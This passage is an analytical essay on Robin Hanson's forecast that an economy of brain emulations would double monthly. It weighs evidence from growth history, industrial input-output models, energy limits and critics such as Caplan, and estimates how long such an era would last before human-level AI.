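This removes the limit that scarce workers place on growth, but it doesn't guarantee fast growth. Suppose capital is worth three years of output, so that B is one third per year, and 5% of it wears out annually. If owners reinvest a quarter of output, the economy grows at 3.3% a year and doubles every 21 years, which is slower than today. If they reinvest everything, it doubles in about two and a half years. For the economy to double every month, capital would have to produce output worth as much as itself in about six weeks with everything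 reinvested, or three weeks with half reinvested.

An em economy could raise B by building fewer houses, shops and offices and by running its factories day and night. If ems were cheap enough, it could also put more workers on each machine.

Hanson made a similar distinction in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He thought producing workers as quickly as employers needed them could easily double or quadruple the growth rate, but the economy would still take about four to seven years to double. He expected the rest of the speed-up to come from computing. The cost of computing falls much faster than the economy grows, and workers made of computers would get cheaper as quickly as computing does. Heavier use of computers would then make them improve even faster.

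### Eighteen months from a formal model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out how much difference this could make. His model is about machines that can replace human labour, so it applies equally to ems and to ordinary AI. Its production function has separate terms for labour, computers and all other capital, with exponents of 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. The human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years, a fall of about 35% a year in continuous terms. While humans do the work, the growth rate is

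(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3%

which doubles output every 16 years. When machines do the work, the exponent for labour moves to the computer term:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45%

Output then doubles every 18 months. If people insist on human workers for some jobs, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

These results depend heavily on the exponents. Raising them all by a fifth, and adjusting technology growth so that the economy before the change grows as it does now, reduces the doubling time from 18 months to less than six. In a version where technology improves with experience, giving machines less than a twentieth of labour's exponent is enough to make growth accelerate without limit. The model explains well why growth might rise about tenfold, but it is a weak forecast because small changes can move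 its results this far. Hanson chose the 18-month case as a conservative one, and its doubling time is 18 times as long as the one in his book.

### The estimate from past eras

Hanson's first argument for a doubling time of a month comes from economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. He assumed that output grows at a steady rate within each era and then switches to a faster one. One version of his model adds four exponential curves together. The other, which he prefers, combines three curves with a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual.

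| Era | Doubling time, three curves | Doubling time, four curves |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | Not included | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next era, if its speed-up matches a past one | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years |

Hanson usually rounds the doubling times to a quarter of a million years, 900 years and 15 years. On those figures, farming sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold. Applied to today's 15 years, the same factors give

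15 years / 250 ≈ 3 weeks

15 years / 60 = 3 months

Hanson, however, gives about a week to a month in IEEE Spectrum and in his book. He may have started from the 6.3 years in his preferred fit, which would give about nine days to five and a half weeks.

The 6.3-year doubling time has not matched later growth well. Hanson explains that the economy now doubles in about 15 years because it is still in a slow transition to the industrial rate, with the halfway point in 2020. His formula makes the growth rate at that point the average of the farming and industrial rates, so output should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years and speeding up. But David Roodman, in an analysis for Open Philanthropy, reports that output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

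The preferred version, with three curves, also did worse in Hanson's own test, which used only data up to 1900 to predict growth over the following century. It predicted a 22-fold increase and the four-curve version predicted a 35-fold one, while the actual increase was 37-fold. But the four-curve version allows a next doubling time of anything from under three weeks to four years. The four-year figure comes from treating the industrial revolution as two smaller speed-ups instead of one large one, and the data don't settle which is right.

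Hanson's estimates have also varied. In June 1998, when he announced the work in Hanson (1998) in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he gave a range of one month to four years for the next doubling time. His paper on machine intelligence cites a median prediction from the same line of research that the economy would switch to doubling every one or two years around 2025, which it has not done. In December 2000, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. A sample of two or three past speed-ups can't be expected to give a stable estimate, and it seems to support this one only weakly.

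Other researchers don't see separate eras in this history at all. In their models a larger economy grows faster, so growth accelerates continuously:

dY/dt = c × Y^(1+e), with e greater than zero

Each doubling then takes less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinite output at a finite date. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model of accelerating population growth that corrects for the recent slowdown. Roodman also describes world growth as faster than exponential. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2000) estimate that their equation breaks down in 2052, give or take ten years.

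Hanson found that a simple curve of this kind was off by 10% on average, while his own fits were off by less than 2%. But the simple curve has fewer numbers to adjust, so we would expect it to fit worse, and it lacks the kind of correction that Kremer made. The data are also too poor for a fine comparison. Most of the ancient figures are population estimates converted into output, and one participant in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* thought them so bad that elaborate statistics might add little to a verbal debate.

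If growth has accelerated continuously, the factors of 60 and 250 depend on where one draws the boundaries between eras, and they can't be used to predict the next jump. That would undermine Hanson's figure of a month, but it wouldn't make very fast growth less likely, because continuous acceleration eventually reaches any growth rate.

Neither account fits the past sixty years well. According to a passage quoted in *Hyperbolic growth*, world growth was about 6% a year in 1965 and had fallen to about 3.5% after output had doubled three more times. One reason may be that people in rich countries have fewer children. For most of history, more output meant more people, who produced still more output. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machines could substitute for human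 labour. With ems, more output would again mean more workers, without the twenty-year wait for each new one. So the history gives some support to Hanson's mechanism, but very little to any particular doubling time.

### The estimate from factories

Hanson's second argument is about engineering and comes from a passage of his book that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Hanson considers a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, the printer could copy itself in about a week. If it took ten times as long, the printer would need five weeks. Hanson concludes that today's manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months.

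The result depends on the parts that the printer can't make, which presumably include the motors and chips that need factories of their own. If those parts took a hundred times as long, copying the printer would take ten months. The calculation also leaves out the plastic, the electricity and the building that houses the printer. An estimate of how fast an economy can copy itself has to include all the inputs to production, and whatever is needed to make those inputs.

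*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in 2026, does this with official US tables that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others. It assumes that machines do all the work, that production methods otherwise stay the same, and that the economy concentrates on the goods it needs to copy itself. It then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system can expand. If labour is free and factories run nearly all the time, with some stops for maintenance, output doubles in about ten months. Doubling would still take six months if every plant ran nonstop. With moderate saving instead of total reinvestment, the doubling time is about two years.

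Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reach a similar figure in *The industrial explosion*. They estimate that fully automated factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Production methods would change once labour was cheap. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes the offices and services that exist only for human workers, assumes factories are run as well as the better ones today, and replaces durable machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, because it is a tiny part of the capital stock for nearly all of its useful life. The paper also allows some industries to return to older methods. A 1947 steel mill used more workers than a modern one but less machinery per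 ton of steel, which would be a good trade if workers were nearly free. Together these changes reduce the central estimate of the doubling time to between four and eight months.

A commenter on the series estimated five weeks for an economy of much smaller machines. Many industrial processes run about five times faster when the equipment is five times smaller, although ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The small machines could later build full-sized ones. This idea suits ems quite well, because Hanson expects some of them to have bodies a few millimetres tall and minds fast enough to match. But nobody has built such an economy, even in part, so this estimate is much weaker evidence than the calculations from existing industries.

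### Energy, materials and waiting

Energy is the tightest physical limit in these calculations. According to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, today's power sources take about a year to produce as much energy as it took to build them. If all their output went into building more power plants, the energy supply would still need about

0.69 × 12 ≈ 8 months

to double. A monthly doubling would require power sources that repaid their energy in about six weeks. Better designs could raise the value of output for a while without more energy, but probably not through many doublings in a row. Free energy wouldn't be enough either, because machine tools and steel would become the next limit. In the author's calculation, it raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year.

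Metal ores matter less. Mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings, which would barely slow growth. Oil is a bigger problem, since building the capital for an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the remaining reserves. An economy that doubled every month would reach that size in two months, so it would already have to be switching to other energy sources by then. Burning coal would be disastrous for the climate, and at present solar power with storage and nuclear power both allow slower growth than fossil fuels do.

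Construction time becomes a much greater obstacle as growth speeds up. Suppose capital produces its own value at a rate r, but new capital takes a time D to come into use. The capital added today then comes from the output of an economy that was smaller by a factor of e^(gD), so

g = r × e^(−gD)

If an economy doubles every month and each new factory takes two months to open, output quadruples during the delay. To sustain that growth rate, capital would have to produce its own value in 11 days, instead of the 44 that would be enough without the delay. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and the series estimates that robots working around the clock might finish large plants in three to six months. Builders add materials gradually, so the average delay between adding them and opening the plant would be two or three months. Workers who think faster would still have to fix faults in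 new chip plants and wait for concrete to harden.

On this evidence, an em economy that used existing kinds of machinery would double about once a year at first, and perhaps every four to eight months after it had reorganised. Doubling every month would require quite different machinery. Davidson and Hadshar think that nanotechnology, which would build things with very small machines, could eventually shorten the doubling time to days, so even faster growth may be physically possible. But a month is still a poor estimate of the doubling time at the start of the em era. If the era lasted a fixed number of doublings, slower growth would make it last longer.

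### Caplan's objections

Caplan called monthly doubling the "single craziest claim" in Hanson's book. He thought the 3D printer argument had superficial appeal, but expected hundreds of bottlenecks in practice, from zoning laws to natural resources. He added that slow humans would have to do any crucial task that ems were bad at. He saw no value in the argument from past eras, since almost all fantastic claims are false and he considered this one fantastic. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

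Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Obstacles probably did delay those eras, but people eventually overcame them. Regulation might likewise delay the em economy, but his book is mostly about what happens afterwards. He also doubted that every government would keep its obstacles if removing them might quickly let a city or nation dominate the world.

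Caplan answered that for the economy to double every month, people would have to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because faster change runs into more of them. He put the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million or less, even if ems existed, and predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him.

Caplan is right about any obstacle that takes a fixed amount of time. A permit that takes a year is a nuisance in an economy growing at 4% a year, but in one that doubles every month, output would grow 4,096-fold before the permit arrived. Ems could process the paperwork in hours if governments let them, though a law that required human officials or public hearings would preserve the delay. Competition between governments would help less than Hanson suggests, because a city that abolished all its rules would still need ore, fuel and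 machinery from places that hadn't. It could quickly double its output several times by buying what it needed, but then it would have to wait for its suppliers or replace them.

But Caplan's scepticism goes too far. In *Hanson's Predictions* he accepts that an em economy would grow "much faster" only if that means a few extra percentage points a year. The calculations from US industry suggest that the physical limit is more than ten times higher than that, even with today's machinery. For growth to be as slow as Caplan expects, governments everywhere would have to prevent most of the possible growth for a long time, or ems would have to be unable to do some essential kind of work. Either may be true, but neither is certain enough to justify giving faster growth only one chance in a million.

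Hanson wrote in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that he and Caplan would make little progress until other economists joined in. Some have since studied the general question. In a working paper revised in 2025, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, because machines could then copy themselves. They describe this result as robust, and it doesn't depend on machines also doing research, which might raise growth further. The result supports the mechanism that Caplan dismissed, though not a doubling time of a month.

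### Weak links, and the price of an em

Economists' main doubt is whether automation would be complete. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, includes a simple model in which income per worker grows at the rate g / (1 − capital's share of income), where g is the growth rate of technology. If technology improves by 1% a year, raising capital's share from a third to nine-tenths increases growth from 1.5% to 10%. But people have been automating work since the industrial revolution, and neither growth rates nor capital's share has risen as the model predicts.

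Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that "weak links" hold growth back. Output depends on many tasks that need one another, so the tasks that improve slowly limit the gains from those that improve quickly. For example, suppose a tenth of spending goes on tasks that nobody can speed up, and other work is a poor substitute for them (an elasticity of substitution of one half). Then even infinite productivity in everything else would raise output only tenfold, or a little over three doublings.

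This objection is stronger against ordinary AI than against ems. An AI system may be excellent at programming but bad at repairing pipes or calming an angry customer, and each gap leaves a weak link. An em of a skilled person could do whatever that person could do, so ems of a few thousand well-chosen people would cover nearly every job, given good enough robot bodies. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson similarly expects ems to become competitive at many tasks at about the same time, because their relative abilities would be so close to ours. The remaining weak links would mostly be physical ones and jobs that laws or customers reserved for humans.

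Ems also have a disadvantage, since they probably need far more computing than AI of similar ability. The LessWrong series assumes that about 10¹⁵ operations per second can replace a human brain, and finds that on that assumption computing adds little to the cost of growth. Even a simple human em would need ten thousand times as much, by the estimate in the 2025 report on brain emulation. When one reader of the series worried that chip production would hold back growth, the author answered that chips are too small a part of the capital stock to matter much. That may not be true for ems, because every worker would need many chips.

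The price of hardware affects how fast an em economy could grow at first. At $30 an hour, a worker who never stops earns about $260,000 a year. At Sandberg's threshold of $1 million for the hardware, an em running at human speed would take nearly four years to earn back its cost, before paying for electricity. Monthly doubling requires ems to earn back their cost in roughly six weeks, so the hardware would have to cost about $30,000. Ems of very productive people might earn more at first, but competition between copies would push their wages down.

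At the roadmap's rates, hardware prices would take about six to ten years to fall from $1 million to $30,000, though heavy investment in chips could shorten that. So if affordable computers are the last requirement to be met, the em era would probably start with several years of much slower growth than Hanson describes. If cell models come last, ems might cost less than $30,000 from the start, and then the main limits on growth would be energy, machinery and construction.

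## How long the interval would be if emulations came first

To turn a doubling time into a length for the em era, one needs to know how many doublings separate cheap ems from human-level ordinary AI. Hanson starts from his estimate that ordinary AI would need two to four centuries at its past pace. He takes three centuries and supposes that ems arrive halfway through:

300 years / 15 years per doubling = 20 doublings

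20 / 2 = 10 doublings left when ems arrive

10 doublings × 1 month = 10 months

A hundred and fifty years of AI progress would happen in less than a year. But the economy would grow about a thousandfold in that time, so Hanson thinks ten months can count as an era.

The halfway point is a round number that doesn't quite fit Hanson's other dates. Half of three centuries is 150 years, but he expects ems within about a century, which would leave about two centuries, or 13 doublings. Hanson accordingly says on his book's website that ordinary AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive.

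His later estimate for AI has the opposite effect. If human-level AI arrives in 2150, as he now thinks most likely, and cheap ems arrive in 2088, only 62 years of progress remain, which is about four doublings, or four months.

### Doublings or years

Hanson measures the interval in doublings of economic output because today's economy grows mainly through innovation. Output doubles only when people's abilities, averaged across all industries, have roughly doubled. If AI research keeps its place relative to the other fields that contribute, AI advances by the same amount with each doubling, whether it takes fifteen years or a month.

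If AI progress instead depended only on calendar time, the remaining 150 years of work would still take 150 years. An economy that doubled every month would double 1,800 times in that period, growing by a factor of about 10⁵⁴². That is physically impossible, so growth would have to slow long before AI arrived. Nobody expects AI progress to be completely independent of economic growth, but some of the work takes calendar time, such as building chip plants and testing robots. Such delays would make the interval longer than Hanson's formula predicts.

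Progress since 2012 suggests a larger error in the other direction. If the whole distance takes 20 doublings of the economy, each doubling should cover 5% of it. The world economy has not quite doubled since 2012, yet AI has almost certainly covered far more than 5%. Companies increased their spending on AI much faster than the economy grew, so AI did not keep its place relative to other fields.

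AI development could pull ahead again in an em economy. Cheap ems would weaken one motive for developing AI, because an employer who can copy an excellent worker for the price of the hardware saves less by automating that worker's job. But total wages would be enormous, so a program that did the same work with a thousandth of the computing power would still be very profitable.

Hanson expects computer hardware to improve more slowly, relative to other technology, than it has in the past, which would delay AI. But in *Variations*, a chapter of his book, he also expects computing costs to keep falling during the em era, and software to become more efficient relative to emulation, so that ems use more of it. Ordinary AI would then seem to gain steadily on ems. It seems safer to treat one step of AI progress per doubling as a minimum.

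### Adjusting the number

Let R be the number of doublings left if everything kept its present proportions. Let r be the speed of AI research relative to other innovation, i the share of growth that comes from innovation (taking today's share as 1), and d the doubling time. Then

number of doublings N = R / (r × i)

length of the interval T = N × d

If ems made AI research twice as fast relative to everything else, r would be 2 and ten doublings would become five. Hanson doubts the effect would be that large. He also expects much of an em economy's growth to come from making more ems, which raises output without bringing AI any closer. If half of growth came from this, i would be one half and ten doublings would become twenty. He thinks the two kinds of adjustment roughly cancel.

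The second adjustment can't lengthen the era indefinitely. In principle, an em economy could double many times by copying its factories and workers without inventing anything, so i could be close to zero. But people now use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth intercepts about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, only 13 doublings more. Even if half of growth came from innovation, twenty doublings would require about a thousand times as many inputs. If energy use grew in proportion, it would exceed a tenth of the sunlight reaching the planet, and nearly all of that energy would end up as heat. An em economy might therefore slow down before it had doubled twenty times.

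The formula also assumes that the economy reaches its new growth rate at once. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that the change could take roughly five years. Suppose that the growth rate rises by a constant percentage each month, from one doubling in fifteen years to one a month. After t years of this climb, the number of doublings is

(e^(λt) − 1) / (15λ), where λ = ln(180) / 5 ≈ 1.04

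That comes to more than 11 doublings after five years. In Hanson's main case, AI would then reach human level shortly before the economy first doubled in a month.

| When cheap ems arrive | Doublings until human-level AI | Doubling every month | Every six months | Every year | Climbing to monthly over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 left | 10 | 10 months | 5 years | 10 years | 4.9 years |
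| 10 left, AI research twice as fast as other innovation | 5 | 5 months | 2.5 years | 5 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 left, AI research ten times as fast | 1 | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 2.7 years |
| 10 left, half of growth from making more ems | 20 | 20 months | 10 years | 20 years | 5.7 years |
| 4 left (ems in 2088, AI due in 2150) | 4 | 4 months | 2 years | 4 years | 4.0 years |
| 0.2 left (AI due in three years at today's growth) | 0.2 | 6 days | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 1.4 years |

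The columns for six months and a year are closer to what existing kinds of machinery seem to allow, and in most of their rows the interval lasts several years.

If economic growth speeds up gradually, the number of doublings has little effect on the length of the interval. Cutting the number of doublings from twenty to four shortens the interval only from 5.7 years to 4.0, because most of them happen near the end. If AI is almost finished when ems arrive, the interval is over a year instead of six days, because the economy has barely begun to accelerate.

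Some of Hanson's critics expect ordinary AI to follow emulations "a few hours later". For that to happen, AI would have to be almost finished already, or ems would have to speed up AI research enormously. Ten monthly doublings take about 7,300 hours, so fitting that progress into three hours would require AI research to run about 2,400 times as fast as innovation elsewhere.

It is hard to know even roughly which row is right. Given how capable AI was by 2026, ems are likely to come first only if AI has stalled. If it has stalled for lack of one idea, it isn't a fixed number of doublings from its goal, because the missing discovery could come in the first week of the em era or not for a very long time. Hanson's method works best for a field that advances by many small steps, and AI looked more like such a field when he made the calculation.

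### How fast ems would think

Hanson wants a career of about a century to fit within one economic doubling, so that an em's early training stays useful until it retires. If the economy doubles every month, this requires a speed of

100 years / (1/12 year) = 1,200 times human speed

For emulations running at about 1,200 times human speed, ten months would last a thousand subjective years. The same ten months would last about 830 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed, and about four at 5 times.

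In *Scales*, another chapter of the book, Hanson argues that even a million times human speed looks feasible. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, at least a million times faster. A neuron usually takes 20 milliseconds or more to react, and the fastest circuits can switch about ten billion times in that time. If a program needed 10,000 switching cycles to compute whether a neuron fires, the em could still run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson adds that energy and cooling might make such fast circuits too expensive to use.

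Over this range, he expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed. An em at 1,000 times human speed costs 1,000 times as much per hour and does 1,000 times as much work, so each piece of work costs the same at any speed. Employers would choose fast ems for reasons other than cost. A fast manager can keep track of more subordinates. One fast programmer can write a whole system that several slower ones would have to coordinate on. A firm racing its competitors can speed up whichever part of a project has fallen behind.

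Communication delays limit how fast an em can usefully run. A signal takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back, which an em at 1,000 times human speed experiences as a tenth of a second, roughly a human reaction time. Ems at that speed could converse naturally within 15 kilometres of each other, but much faster ems would notice pauses when they talked across a city. Hanson puts the common speed within a factor of four of 1,000, so ten months could last from about 210 to 3,300 subjective years. He expects the first ems to run near human speed and most to switch to the faster speed early in the era.

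The argument about careers is weaker than the others. People today live through nearly three economic doublings in a forty-year career, and they retrain or otherwise cope. If the economy doubled every month, ems would need to run at only 180 times human speed to experience fifteen years per doubling, as people do now. At that speed, they would experience ten months as 150 years.

Hanson's reasoning about careers also works for an economy that grows more slowly than he expects. If the economy doubled every six months, an em running at 200 times human speed could fit a century-long career into one doubling, and would still experience ten doublings as a thousand years. So if employers choose speeds that fit a career into one doubling, slower growth makes the em era longer by the calendar without making it shorter for ems.

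Present hardware is nowhere near these speeds. A 2026 estimate for a fairly detailed brain model puts the maximum at about 5 times human speed. The model would occupy roughly 20,000 GPUs, because fewer could not hold all the synapses in memory. The program has to update every neuron for each 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the GPUs must finish one update before any can start the next. At N times human speed, that leaves

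100 / N microseconds per update

Each GPU needs about 11 microseconds to compute its own share of the neurons. At 5 times human speed, it has 20 microseconds for each update, which leaves 9 for exchanging signals with the other GPUs. At 10 times human speed, it has only 10 microseconds, less than the computation takes. Adding GPUs would cost more and give each one fewer neurons to compute, but it would not make the network faster. At 100 times human speed, each update has to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return.

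This limit applies to today's general-purpose chips, which ems are unlikely to run on. Engineers could build chips that keep each neuron's data next to the circuits that use it. Signals between distant parts of a real brain also take a millisecond or more to arrive, so distant parts of the simulation might not have to exchange messages at every step. The laws of physics are not an obstacle, since the quantum limit that Sandberg (2018) describes would in principle let a kilogram of matter change state in about 10⁻⁵¹ seconds if all its mass counted as usable energy.

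Still, computers have become cheaper in recent decades mostly by doing more operations at once, rather than by doing each one much faster. If that continues, ems will become numerous as prices fall before they become fast. A thousand ems at human speed can do as much work in a month as one em at 1,000 times that speed, but each experiences only a month. A speed 1,000 times human is a reasonable guess for specialised hardware in a mature em economy, but speeds closer to human are more likely in the first few years.

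### Long enough for whom

Peter McCluskey set the least demanding standard, writing on Bayesian Investor that Hanson's book is still valuable if an em-dominated world lasts even one subjective decade. Ten months would meet this standard if ems ran at 12 times human speed, and four months would if they ran at 30 times. Ems limited to 5 times human speed would experience less than a decade in either period, but more than two decades if the economy took five years to reach its full growth rate. McCluskey added that Hanson's analysis would not necessarily become obsolete when something stranger happened.

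Hanson asks for an interval of more than a decade. He thinks ten subjective centuries would leave plenty of time for cultural and social change, and that even five would make the era worth studying.

Past economic growth, not just AI forecasts, supports Hanson's guess that the emulation era would last a year or two. He counts seven to ten economic doublings in each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras. In his paper on long-term growth, he similarly finds that world output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each era, or about eight doublings. If the next era also lasted about ten doublings, each taking a month or two, it would end within a year or two.

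But the industrial era hasn't finished. If ems are a century away, the economy will have doubled nearly seven more times by then, bringing the era's total to 14 to 17 doublings. So the pattern is based on two completed eras, and the third looks likely not to fit. The pattern also concerns eras in general, so it gives no reason to think that ordinary AI would end the em era. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson suggests other possibilities, such as a language in which ems could express and manipulate brain states, or markets that let them combine their beliefs on many topics at once.

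Few ems would live through the whole era at full speed. Hanson expects that at any one time most ems will be short-lived copies, which do a few hours of work and then end or retire. Those that continue have useful careers of about a subjective century, so about eight careers could follow one another in ten months. Older ems would mostly retire to much slower speeds, so the era would seem short to them.

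Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that halving an em's speed halves its computing costs but not the cost of storing its memories, so slowing down further saves little once storage costs as much as computing. Hanson's middle estimate of the speed at which the two costs are equal is one ten-billionth of human speed. At that rate, an em would experience an eighteen-month era as about five thousandths of a second. Grace notes that even if the em economy lasted a thousand years, such an em would in effect jump straight to whatever came next.

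For biological humans, ten months is about the length of a pregnancy, and most governments would pass only one annual budget in that time. Yet people would lose nearly all paid work while the economy grew a thousandfold. An investment of $1,000 that kept up with growth would be worth about $1 million by the end of the era. People without investments would have no wages either, and ten months is very little time to set up a new system of public support.

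Hanson therefore told MIT IDE that people should prepare well in advance instead of waiting for clear signs. He recommended that everyone have assets or insurance for this case, and that governments be ready to loosen regulations quickly so that ems could develop nearby. Even if the em era lasted only months, it would matter to humans because it could determine who owned almost everything when it ended. Humans and retired ems would also care greatly about what came next.

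### Two transitions instead of one

If ems come first and ordinary AI follows, the world goes through two upheavals. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's discussion in *Superintelligence*, lists several reasons why the second might be less dangerous than AI arriving in a world without ems. Ems would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them. A machine is probably easier to control when its abilities are closer to one's own. If ems were smarter than today's humans, they might also do this more competently. And the group that first developed ems might have a large enough lead to build AI carefully, without pressure from rivals.

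The first transition has dangers of its own, however, and the world has to survive both. Let p₁ be the chance of catastrophe when ems arrive and p₂ the chance when AI follows. The total is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose, for illustration, that AI would carry a 20% risk if it came first. If ems came first, carried an 8% risk and reduced the later risk from AI to 12%, the total risk would be 19%, only slightly lower. If they reduced the later risk only to 15%, the total would be 22%, slightly higher than if AI had come first. According to the reading group's summary, Bostrom thinks ems would probably make the first transition safer than AI would, but that the net effect is unclear once the later transition to AI is included.

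How much ems could reduce the second risk depends partly on how long they have to prepare. Ten months would give an em safety researcher over 800 years at 1,000 times human speed, but about four years at 5 times. But the ems building AI could run just as fast, so higher speed alone would not put safety research ahead. A longer em era would help more if ems used the extra doublings to move a larger share of their researchers to controlling AI before anyone finished building it. A longer era would also give rival groups more time to catch up with the leader, which would weaken one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting the second transition to go better.

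## Whether emulated researchers would bring ordinary AI quickly

About ten doublings would separate cheap ems from ordinary AI if AI research kept its usual place among other fields. Many of Hanson's readers expect it to leap ahead instead. In the strongest version of their argument, which Hanson sets out himself, someone copies the best AI researchers a million times and runs every copy a million times faster than a human. Each copy is 100 times as productive as an average researcher, and the field has so far had only about a thousand average researchers at a time. Research effort therefore rises by a factor of

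(1,000,000 × 1,000,000 × 100) / 1,000 = 10¹¹

If progress rises in proportion to research effort, emulated researchers would do three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. The usual claim that AI would follow ems within a few hours is modest by comparison. Somebody would pay for the ems, because the first group to reach human-level AI would gain enormously.

Hanson makes four replies. They concern the cost of fast ems, the gains in other fields, the differences between researchers, and diminishing returns.

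### The cost of fast ems

The cost of an em rises at least in proportion to its speed, so a million ems running a million times faster than humans would cost at least as much as a trillion ems running at human speed. Hanson says the economy would have to grow a great deal before anyone could afford that.

The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers today. An em economy that put one worker in a hundred into AI research would need a hundred trillion workers to supply this team, nearly 30,000 times today's workforce. If the workforce grew in step with output, reaching that size would take about 15 doublings, so the em era would have lasted longer than Hanson's ten doublings before the project could begin.

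This rules out the tenth of a second, but it is a much weaker objection to a smaller project. A million ems at human speed would cost $30 billion if each cost $30,000, roughly the price that monthly doubling requires. That is a small part of what AI companies already spend each year. If ems started at $1 million each, the same number would cost $1 trillion, and developers would probably have to start with fewer.

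Ems could also get cheaper quickly. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a November 2008 post by Carl Shulman, quotes Hanson as expecting emulation builders to find "several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains" easily at first. A thousandfold gain would make a large team as affordable as ten doublings of the economy would. The builders would probably make some of these gains before they had an em worth selling, but any later gains would weaken Hanson's reply.

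### Equal gains in other fields

Hanson also points out that fast ems could speed up any research that doesn't have to wait for physical processes. The number of doublings depends on how fast AI research goes relative to everything else.

Suppose that a share p of innovation can't speed up at all, while the rest, including AI, becomes m times as fast. If the fields' contributions simply add up, the speed of AI research relative to innovation as a whole is

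m / ((1 − p) × m + p)

This never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large m is. AI research gains at most 25% relative to the average if a fifth of innovation is stuck, and at most a factor of two if half is stuck.

The weakness is in adding the fields together. Slow fields can hold back the value of fast ones, as when a better design for an electric motor is worth little until someone has mined the copper and built the factory. AI research has fewer delays of this kind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mostly digital field with many clear measures of success. AI research could therefore advance well ahead of an economy slowed by mining and construction.

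Even where other fields could speed up as much as AI, someone would have to fund the research, and investors might favour AI, as they have since 2012.

### How much better the best researchers are

Hanson's third reply is that nobody should expect a team of ems to be 100 times as productive as average researchers. Some people publish far more papers than others, but much of this difference is unpredictable. If young copies of the most prolific people had gone into other areas, many would have done less well. Ability varies more in pure mathematics, but that field contributes only a small part of innovation.

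This is probably right, but not much depends on it. Without the factor of 100, three centuries of work would take ten seconds instead of a tenth of a second. Employers also wouldn't have to bet on young researchers, because they could scan someone who had already succeeded in AI and have the copies, with the same skill but not the same luck, work on the same kind of problem.

Peter McCluskey thinks Hanson neglects intelligence here. On Bayesian Investor, he cites Garrett Jones's suggestion that 40 extra IQ points raise a country's productivity by 50%. Since AI research presumably depends more on intelligence than truck driving does, McCluskey finds it fairly plausible that smarter workers alone would more than double the rate of AI progress. But today's AI researchers are already highly selected, so copying the best of them would raise the field's average by less than 40 points. A factor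 of two would also still leave five of Hanson's ten doublings.

McCluskey expected other advantages to add to this. Ems who worked on AI might run relatively fast, good data for training and testing might become cheap, and experiments on ems might help guide the research. His 15% chance that Hanson was right about the timing of ordinary AI is conditional on Hanson's assumptions about ems, so it is not an estimate of how likely a world with ems is.

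### Diminishing returns

Hanson's last reply is that useful progress rises much more slowly than the number of researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a formula for this from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work or have trouble coordinating, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". β measures "fishing out", the tendency for ideas to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

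According to Hanson, measurements in some fields suggest that progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, so λ is about one half. He adds that most innovation doesn't come from formal research. He also argues that if progress were proportional to the number of researchers, countries would be investing far too little in research, and those that invested more would grow much faster, which the data don't show. This last argument is weak because a country that does little research can still use what others discover. Comparisons between countries can therefore understate the value of research to the world as a whole.

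But suppose Hanson is right about the square root, and ignore fishing out for the moment. A millionfold increase in researchers then makes progress a thousand times faster. If 150 years of work remain when ems arrive, they take

150 × 365 / 1,000 ≈ 55 days

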